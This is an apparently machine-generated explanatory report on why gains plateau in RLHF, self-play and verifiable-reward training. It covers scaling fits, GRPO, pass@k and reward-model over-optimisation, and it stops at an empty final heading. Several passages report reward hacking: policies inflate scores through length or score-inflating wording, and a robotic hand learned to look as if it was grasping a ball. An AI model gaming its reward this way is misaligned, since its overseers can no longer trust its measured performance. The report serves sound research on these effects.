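# Diminishing returns in RLHF, self-play and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

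## How training on feedback works, and what counts as a plateau

Reinforcement learning improves a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In supervised learning, by contrast, the system imitates correct examples supplied to it. Developers used reinforcement learning to build the strongest programs for chess and Go, and they now use it as a late stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the pretrained model.

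Gains from this later stage tend to come quickly and then slow down. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, observed an almost straight rise during roughly the first pass through their training problems, followed by a bending curve. People call the slowdown a plateau or diminishing returns, but these terms cover several different events, some of which have little to do with the limits of the method. In this report, a plateau is a stretch of training in which more compute brings little or no measured gain. A claim that a run has reached a plateau means little unless it specifies the measure and the range of compute.

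### The loop

In each round of training, the model receives a batch of prompts and generates outputs, and a scoring procedure scores each output with a number. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The updated model then starts the next round. In most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, each round used 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, and their longest run lasted about 7,400 rounds.

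Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. A rollout is one complete output. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning being studied.

The optimiser can act only on outputs that the policy has produced, so the starting model matters a great deal. A model with random parameters would almost never produce a working program or a correct solution, which would leave the optimiser with almost no successes to make more probable. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason reinforcement learning for language models always starts from a pretrained model.

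### Three sources of the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict such choices. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, set out the usual training loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( R(x, preferred) − R(x, rejected) )

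R is the reward model's score for a response to prompt x, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 50%; if the first scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of rollouts without further human work. But its scores are only predictions of what people prefer, and a policy trained against them for long enough may learn to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

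The rules of a game determine who has won, so the result can serve as the score. AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, dropped the human games that its predecessor AlphaGo started from and, as Shen and colleagues note, learned stronger play from self-play alone. In self-play the policy plays against a version of itself, so the opponent gets stronger as the policy improves. The win rate in training does not measure progress, because a player that meets an equal copy of itself wins about half the decisive games, whether both are beginners or champions. Measuring improvement requires a fixed set of opponents or a rating scale.

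The remaining source is a verifier, a procedure outside the policy that checks an output. Training against one is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, Khatri and colleagues discarded the model's working and used software to compare the final answer with the known one. For programming, they ran the code against unit tests, small checks of whether a program returns the right result. A correct attempt earned +1 and an incorrect one −1. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, instead gave partial rewards, scoring code by the fraction of ten tests it passed. Shen and colleagues treated chess as a verifiable task rather than as a game. They trained small models on chess puzzles, with no opponent learning alongside, and gave a reward of 1 only when every move matched the known solution.

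A verifier is usually more dependable than a reward model, but narrower. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

### What the update maximises

Training on the score alone can pull a model far from the fluent text it learned in pretraining. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away. Hou and colleagues give the standard objective:

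maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the expected reward r for a rollout y that the policy π generates in response to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model that training started from, and the developers choose the number β. The KL divergence measures how much π differs from π_ref, and is zero when they are identical. It is the average, over rollouts from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of a rollout's probability under π to its probability under π_ref.

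Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the good answer. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives it about 88% of the time, and with β at 1, about 73%. Raising the probability further would increase the penalty more than the reward. So the penalty can stop improvement by itself, even with a flawless score and unlimited compute, and a flat curve under a strong penalty may only reflect the value of β. This often doesn't apply in RLVR. Wolfe notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that developers increasingly leave the penalty out, as Khatri and colleagues did.

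The optimiser also needs a standard of comparison, because a reward of 1 means something different on an easy problem than on a hard one. Older methods train an additional model to estimate the reward that a prompt will bring. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without it: the policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt competes with the group's average. The result is the advantage, which Khatri and colleagues restate as

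advantage of rollout i = ( reward of i − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

In a group of four rollouts with one correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The correct rollout differs from the mean by 0.75 and each of the others by −0.25. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference, is √0.1875, or about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.58 for each incorrect one. If three of the four were correct, each success would get only +0.58 and the failure −1.73, so a success counts three times as much when it is the only one in the group as when it is one of three. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes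 nothing to the update. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. The optimiser raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits this change. A token stops contributing to the update once the ratio of its new probability to its old one rises above a set limit (commonly 1.2) when the advantage is positive, or falls below another (commonly 0.8) when it is negative.

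How the advantage is computed and where the score comes from are separate choices. Wolfe points out that the original work on GRPO used a reward model, though readers often assume that GRPO replaces it because GRPO became popular together with verifiers. A weakness in the advantage formula is therefore not necessarily a weakness of RLVR, and the optimiser does not cause the reward model's errors.

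### What the curves measure

Most training curves plot pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Researchers average over many attempts at each problem to reduce noise. For example, Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model try each of them 16 times every 100 training steps.

Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has about a 68% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts.

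Coverage is the share of problems that a model can solve within a large fixed number of attempts, measured by pass@k at large k. Cheng and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, a problem that the model solves once in 200 tries on average has a 99% chance of counting as solved, although it adds almost nothing to pass@1. Two models can therefore have the same pass@1 and very different coverage. A model that always solves the same half of the problems has a pass@1 of 50% and a coverage of 50%, while one that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1 but a coverage close to 100%. If training turned the second model into the first, pass@1 would show a plateau while coverage fell by about half.

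Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For options with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log p. Two equally likely options give 0.69 (in natural logarithms), while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. For a language model, researchers usually compute entropy at each token and average it over the rollout. When entropy is near zero, the model produces almost the same output every time, so a group of attempts has few differences from which to compute advantages.

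The same scores can look flatter or steeper depending on what the horizontal axis measures. Some researchers count training steps, others GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), and others arithmetic operations. Shen and colleagues estimate ten operations per parameter for every token the policy processes: two to generate it, two to evaluate it under the reference policy and six for the update. Curves plotted against steps and GPU-hours can differ in shape because rollouts often get longer during a run, so each step takes more GPU time.

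### Four things called a plateau

Scores sometimes level off because the test is too easy to show further improvement. A model that solves 97 problems out of 100 can gain at most three more, however much it is still learning, so measuring its progress requires a harder test. Shen and colleagues sorted their chess puzzles by difficulty and found that their stronger models soon came close to the top score on the easiest ones, which pushed the estimated gain from further training towards zero. Most of the models were still well short of the top score on harder puzzles, and the researchers based their main analysis of the rate of improvement on those.

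Log-linear returns look flat for a different reason. Here each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, say five points. Going from 1 to 10 GPU-hours costs nine hours and brings five points; going from 1,000 to 10,000 costs nine thousand hours and brings five points. On an ordinary axis the curve seems to level off, and on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line that is not approaching anything. The budget runs out before the improvement does. (A percentage cannot rise beyond 100, so for pass@1 the line has to bend somewhere.)

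A recipe can also approach its asymptote, the score that a fitted curve nears as compute grows without limit. The curve then flattens even on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the score less than the last one did. This is the strongest meaning of "plateau" and the hardest to establish, because no one can run an experiment with unlimited compute.

Finally, a score may peak and then fall. In RLHF the usual cause is over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or drops. A run with a good verifier can also decline. The starting recipe of Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its outputs were exceeding the length limit. A curve that can only rise will not describe such a run, and an asymptote fitted to the data from before the fall would be misleading.

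### The sigmoid and its middle

To put a number on the asymptote, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the score R as a function of compute C:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the score before the training starts and A the asymptote. Cmid is the compute at which the run has achieved half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The log-linear alternative has no ceiling:

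R(C) = Rref + S · log10(C / Cref)

Rref is the score at some reference amount of compute Cref, and S is the gain per tenfold.

Suppose R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 10. The table compares this sigmoid with the tangent line at its midpoint, which rises by 0.23 for each tenfold increase in C.

| Compute C | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
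| 30 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 1.09 |

Between C = 3 and C = 30, a tenfold increase in compute, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.013. Noise in real evaluations can easily hide a gap of that size, so someone who had seen only this middle part of the run could not tell which curve it was following. With more compute, one curve approaches 0.6, while the other passes 100% before C reaches 10,000.

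Shen and colleagues derive the reason. At any point on the sigmoid, the gain per tenfold is approximately

B · 2.3 · (share of the total gain already achieved) · (distance still to go to A)

This product is small at both ends and largest in between, where it changes slowly enough to look constant. A low rate of improvement can therefore mean that a run is near its start or near its ceiling. In the example, the gain per tenfold increase in C is about 0.08 at both C = 1 and C = 100, but the run still has 0.36 to gain at C = 1 and only 0.04 at C = 100. Shen and colleagues used the log-linear form because they could not estimate a ceiling from their data, and most of their runs did not reach the flat part of the curve.

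Cheng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice when they fitted both forms to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The curves were often nearly indistinguishable until the team extended the runs to 350 steps. For the same set of scores from one run on a programming test, the fitted asymptote was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in steps.

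The estimated asymptote also depends on the formula fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the distance to the asymptote shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, to the first half of their longest run. This gave an asymptote of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out more of the early data. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the finished run levelled off near 0.65. That is good evidence for the sigmoid on this run, although their search considered only sigmoid asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out a value near 1. According to Wolfe, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fitted a power law to the error rate instead. An error rate that follows such a law falls towards zero, so the formula itself implies a ceiling of 100%.

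Even a well-measured asymptote applies only to the conditions held constant during the run. Khatri and colleagues specify a "fixed model and training data" for their equation, but the asymptote also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same problems and verifier. Other limits may be harder to raise. Changing the optimiser will not correct errors in a reward model, and a fixed set of problems may eventually contain none from which the policy can still learn. The cause of a plateau can't be identified from the curve alone, so researchers have to change one part of the loop at a time and see whether the plateau moves. For RLHF, self-play and RLVR alike, they need to distinguish plateaus specific to one run from those that would limit any loop of this kind.

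## Learned reward models: why RLHF gains peak

A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it scores some outputs higher than people would and others lower. Training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs, and the reward model overrates an unusually large share of these. Early in training this matters little, because most high-scoring outputs are better. Later, the score rises mainly because of the reward model's errors, while the quality of the outputs as judged by people levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

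Some of the error behaves like random noise added to the true quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the noise slows improvement but never reverses it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that selecting for a high score in this case selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of measured reward brings half a point of real quality on average.

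Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the length at which people stop finding them better. The training data contain no answers that long, so the reward model has never learned to give them lower scores.

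### The over-optimisation curve

Tracking the decline with human judges would be expensive, because people would have to rate the policy's outputs repeatedly during training. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of outputs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score as a stand-in for true quality.

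They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy generates n outputs, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the results followed two formulas:

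best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimated α and β from the data, separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Broadly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results of a run that went up to n = 60,000.

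Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β · e^(α/β − 1).

The table works through the reinforcement-learning formula with α = 1 and two values of β. The numbers are illustrative.

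| KL divergence | d | Gold score, β = 0.5 | Gold score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

With β at 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4, then falls back to zero at about 55. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a KL divergence of about 20.

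A larger reward model has much the same effect. When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Early gains were therefore similar, but they peaked later and higher with larger proxies. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed with proxy size, and β again fell. More training data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

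Adding a KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. At a given KL divergence, the score was no better with the penalty than without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The same curve appears in direct methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices between outputs.

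### Plateaus in larger runs

To look for limits in a more realistic setting, Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They measured most of the results on tests with known answers. Their reward models learned from human preferences and from labels marking mathematics and programming solutions as right or wrong.

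Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The next table gives the averages after training with GRPO and with an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

| Reward model | Rollouts per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
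| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Under PPO, four times as many rollouts added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and only 0.1 with the larger one. Across all their tests, Hou and colleagues saw the biggest improvements when they went from one rollout per prompt to four, and they recommend four or eight. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, 16 rollouts clearly lowered the score, and the smaller reward model did better than the larger one. They suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference data.

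More prompts did not help much either. In runs on more than 200,000 prompts, the training reward rose steadily, while scores on mathematics and programming improved quickly and then barely moved. Since the reward was still rising, the KL penalty had not stopped optimisation, and the policy was getting better at something the tests did not measure.

Some of the shortfall must come from the training procedure rather than the reward model. When Hou and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of N outputs from a policy they had not trained further, scores rose considerably more than they did from training on N rollouts. The reward models could therefore select better answers than the trained policies had learned to give. Switching between PPO and GRPO did not close this gap, as their average scores differed by at most 0.3 points.

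Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The experiment can't separate two possible explanations: a larger policy starts from a higher score and has less room to improve, and a fixed reward model may not reliably score its very good outputs higher than its good ones.

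In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an existing set of one million and trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters. Its overall test score peaked at 37.7 near step 3,500 and then declined. The same model also reached 37.7 with only the original million prompts.

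Their reward model compared each output with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant the output was better than the reference. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5. When the researchers read the outputs, they found many were worse than the references and contained wording patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

In the same study, the entropy of the policy's outputs also fell throughout training. This is a separate obstacle, because even a corrected reward model provides little training signal when the outputs are nearly identical.

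How long the scores kept improving depended on the type of reward. On tasks that a verifier checked, such as programming problems with unit tests, they improved for the whole run. On tasks where the reward model could compare an output with a known correct answer, they improved until about step 2,800. Where it had only a good sample answer to compare with, they improved until about step 2,100. These were different kinds of task, so the reward may not explain the whole difference, but the order is what one would expect if errors in the score cause the decline. (Verifiers make errors too, though here they were harder to exploit.)

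Shen, Liu and colleagues responded by changing the prompts. Their method, Pre-PPO, kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores, where the policy had the least opportunity to collect undeserved reward. They also trained on programming and mathematics first. On a harder set of tests, the two changes together raised the smaller model's score from 23.9 to 25.1 and that of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.4. Pre-PPO alone raised the larger model's score to 35.1. Human evaluators gave the larger model 67.6 with both changes and 64.4 with the standard recipe.

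The new recipe kept entropy higher in creative writing, but entropy was lower than before in mathematics and programming. Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse. Careful selection therefore recovered a little over one point on the tests from a pool of data that would have brought no gain if used whole.

### Collecting fresh preferences

All these results come from training a policy against a fixed reward model. In practice, developers can ask people to compare the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on those comparisons, so that its training data includes the outputs it has been overrating.

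Gao and colleagues estimated what such iterated RLHF might achieve. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in the rounds add up. After k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, the gold score would be

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of retraining. Under this formula, every round adds the same gain if each stops at its own peak. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

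Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. But the gains shrank with each round, and most methods improved little after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method they tried.

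The most reliable method was to train the reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restart the policy from its original parameters each time. Gao and colleagues assumed that the policy's changes accumulate across rounds, which restarting prevents, so this does not directly test their formula. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it never recovered from its early over-optimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They blame falling entropy, a problem the ByteDance team had also met. The policy's outputs had already lost too much variety for a better reward model to help.

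Retraining more often can prevent some of this. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated the human raters. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks estimated how uncertain the reward model being trained was about each pair of responses. The simulated rater then compared the pair with the greatest uncertainty.

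With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Standard RLHF was judged by its best checkpoint, so the difference does not come from training it past its peak. The more than tenfold reduction in labels weakens the conclusion that RLHF itself scales badly. Asghari and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues' findings as the problem they set out to address.

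Asghari and colleagues' claim of a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons is much less secure. It depends on extending two fitted curves far beyond the data, and the formula makes the win rate approach 100% by construction. Fresh labels alone were not enough to keep training stable. Earlier methods of continuous updating collapsed after a number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Part of what looks like over-optimisation may therefore be instability in the optimiser, which a better reward model would not fix.

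Other researchers are trying to keep the reward model up to date with fewer resources. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses information from inside the policy to adapt the reward model during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model on the policy's new outputs, sorted by the reward model's own scores. This is close to training a model on its own judgments, and it adds no new evidence about what people prefer.

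### How much more data and larger reward models help

Fresh comparisons appear to add less value as their number grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted far worse.

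The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Imagine that the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a bell curve. The best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, so each further draw raises the expected best by less. Comparisons can only help a policy choose among responses that appear in them, so their value grows just as slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain in quality:

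gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets limits the gain. That limit is either how far the policy may move from its starting point or how many comparisons there are to guide it, and raising the other has no effect. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by 41%, and doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion.

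This return is slower than a log-linear one, but the limit assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Asghari and colleagues chose theirs using what the reward model had already learned, so the proof does not cover their method. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using best-of-n sampling and by reweighting existing outputs, but not yet with a trained policy or human labels.

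Larger reward models still help, as they did in 2022. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses, and about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a 2025 mathematics competition. On programming tests the differences were within 1%. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer outputs, the error that Gao and colleagues had used as an example. With the largest, which was about ten times the size, output length stayed much more stable. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models was a poor predictor of which would work best in training.

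The evidence is less clear for reasoning reward models, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed reasoning reward model. The largest policy reached the highest peak but started to decline at about step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded run. When the reward model gave only a verdict, quality rose with policy size across all sizes tested.

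In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that their two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and that the larger one moved away from its starting point more slowly, so it did not reach its peak in fewer steps. The 2026 policies show the opposite order. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, with direct methods, a policy with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. The effect of policy size is therefore unsettled, but the rise and fall itself is much better supported. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

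Most experiments that measure how far a remedy moves the peak use a model in place of people and treat its judgments as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels add another source of error, because people sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A new reward model trained on fresh comparisons from people who make the same mistake would learn the same error.

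## Training without new outside labels

Some methods avoid the cost and errors of new human comparisons by training without any new outside judgments. The model grades its own answers, takes a majority vote among them, or learns to make them resemble a fixed set of existing answers. Each further round needs only compute, but it adds no new information about what is right, so any improvement has to come from the model's existing abilities or from the fixed set of answers.

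### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in three rounds. Round 1 was supervised training on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In the later rounds, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of five. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Round 2 used 3,964 pairs and round 3 used 6,942.

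| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate rose by about five points in each self-graded round, with no sign of a plateau. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, which became more than twice as long, and longer answers tend to get higher scores in such comparisons. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and favoured the later rounds.

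During the two self-graded rounds, the model's grading improved much less than its answers. Its agreement with human rankings rose by only three percentage points, after earlier training on grading examples had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%. A version of Llama 2 trained only on the human-written answers had produced those examples, and the researchers kept only the ones whose scores agreed with human rankings. The process also relied on other models, with a different model writing the new prompts and Claude 2 helping to decide when to stop each round. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

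Later experiments reached that point quickly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with a control on answer length. The starting model won 22.9% of comparisons, and four rounds raised this to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. The last round added 0.6 points, compared with 4.5 in the round before. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judging Llama 3 model rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9% in the third round. That experiment used the same prompts in every round, and the researchers suspect that new prompts would have reduced the fall.

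### Imitating a fixed set of answers

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, does away with grading. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a dataset of prompts with good answers. In each round the current model answers the same prompts, and training makes the dataset's answers more probable relative to the model's own. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. If each round is trained to its optimum, the probability of an answer changes as follows, up to rescaling:

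new probability ∝ current probability × ( dataset probability / current probability )^(1/λ)

A larger λ means smaller steps. Once the model gives every answer as often as the dataset does, the ratio is 1 and training no longer changes the model. Chen and colleagues prove that training has its optimum only at this point.

Suppose the dataset gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the model starts at 50% for each. With λ = 2, the model gives A 67% of the time after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three. The gains shrink from 17 points to 7 and then 3. The model approaches 80% but never passes it, even if A is the correct answer.

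The gains shrank similarly in practice. Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 58.14 on six tests. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and the last two together added about 1.0. Training longer in the first round did not match the second round's score, so the model needed fresh answers of its own to train against. The dataset's answers in this experiment came from an OpenAI model, although the researchers describe them as human. They acknowledge that a fixed set of target answers limits how much the method can improve the model.

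Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, explain why changing the algorithm does not remove this ceiling. They describe SPIN as a game between a policy π and a reward function r:

max over r, min over π: E[ r(dataset answers) ] − E[ r(policy's answers) ]

Training adjusts the reward function to separate the model's answers from the dataset's, and adjusts the policy to make them indistinguishable. SPIN and related methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the two sets of answers. SPIN sets no limit on the reward, so training can overfit to pairs in which the model's answer was at least as good as the dataset's. Li and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the reward within fixed bounds, and they report more stable training and better results. The policy is still trained to match the dataset, so a better algorithm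 can bring the model closer to the limit set by the dataset's answers, but raising that limit requires better answers.

### What a majority vote reinforces

Many mathematics problems have a short final answer, so the model can vote on it. It attempts each problem several times, and the most common answer takes the place of the answer key. Attempts that end in this answer earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where such training leads. Suppose each round maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy at the start of that round. If the majority answer has probability p before the round, its probability afterwards is

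p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

The odds in favour of the majority answer therefore grow by the same factor every round. With β at 1 the factor is about 2.7, and an answer that starts at 60% develops like this:

| Round | Majority answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

Accuracy on this problem rises from 60% to 99% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 40% to 1% if it is wrong and the other 40% of attempts were right. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on how common an answer is. Real training takes a single step per round and makes only part of this change, but in the same direction. The KL penalty does not stop the process, because the reference policy moves along with the model.

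If the majority answer is right on seven out of ten problems like this one and wrong on the other three, pass@1 starts at 54% and rises towards 70%, the score the original model would have got by voting. Coverage starts near 100% and falls towards 70%, because the model stops producing the right answer to the other three. In this calculation, training makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

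He and colleagues call this effect sharpening, in which the model's probability becomes concentrated on the outputs it already favoured. They extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies one of the simplest, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own response. With β at 1, one round under the same objective squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three responses with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would change to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

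To test sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of its original answer.

### How long the gains last

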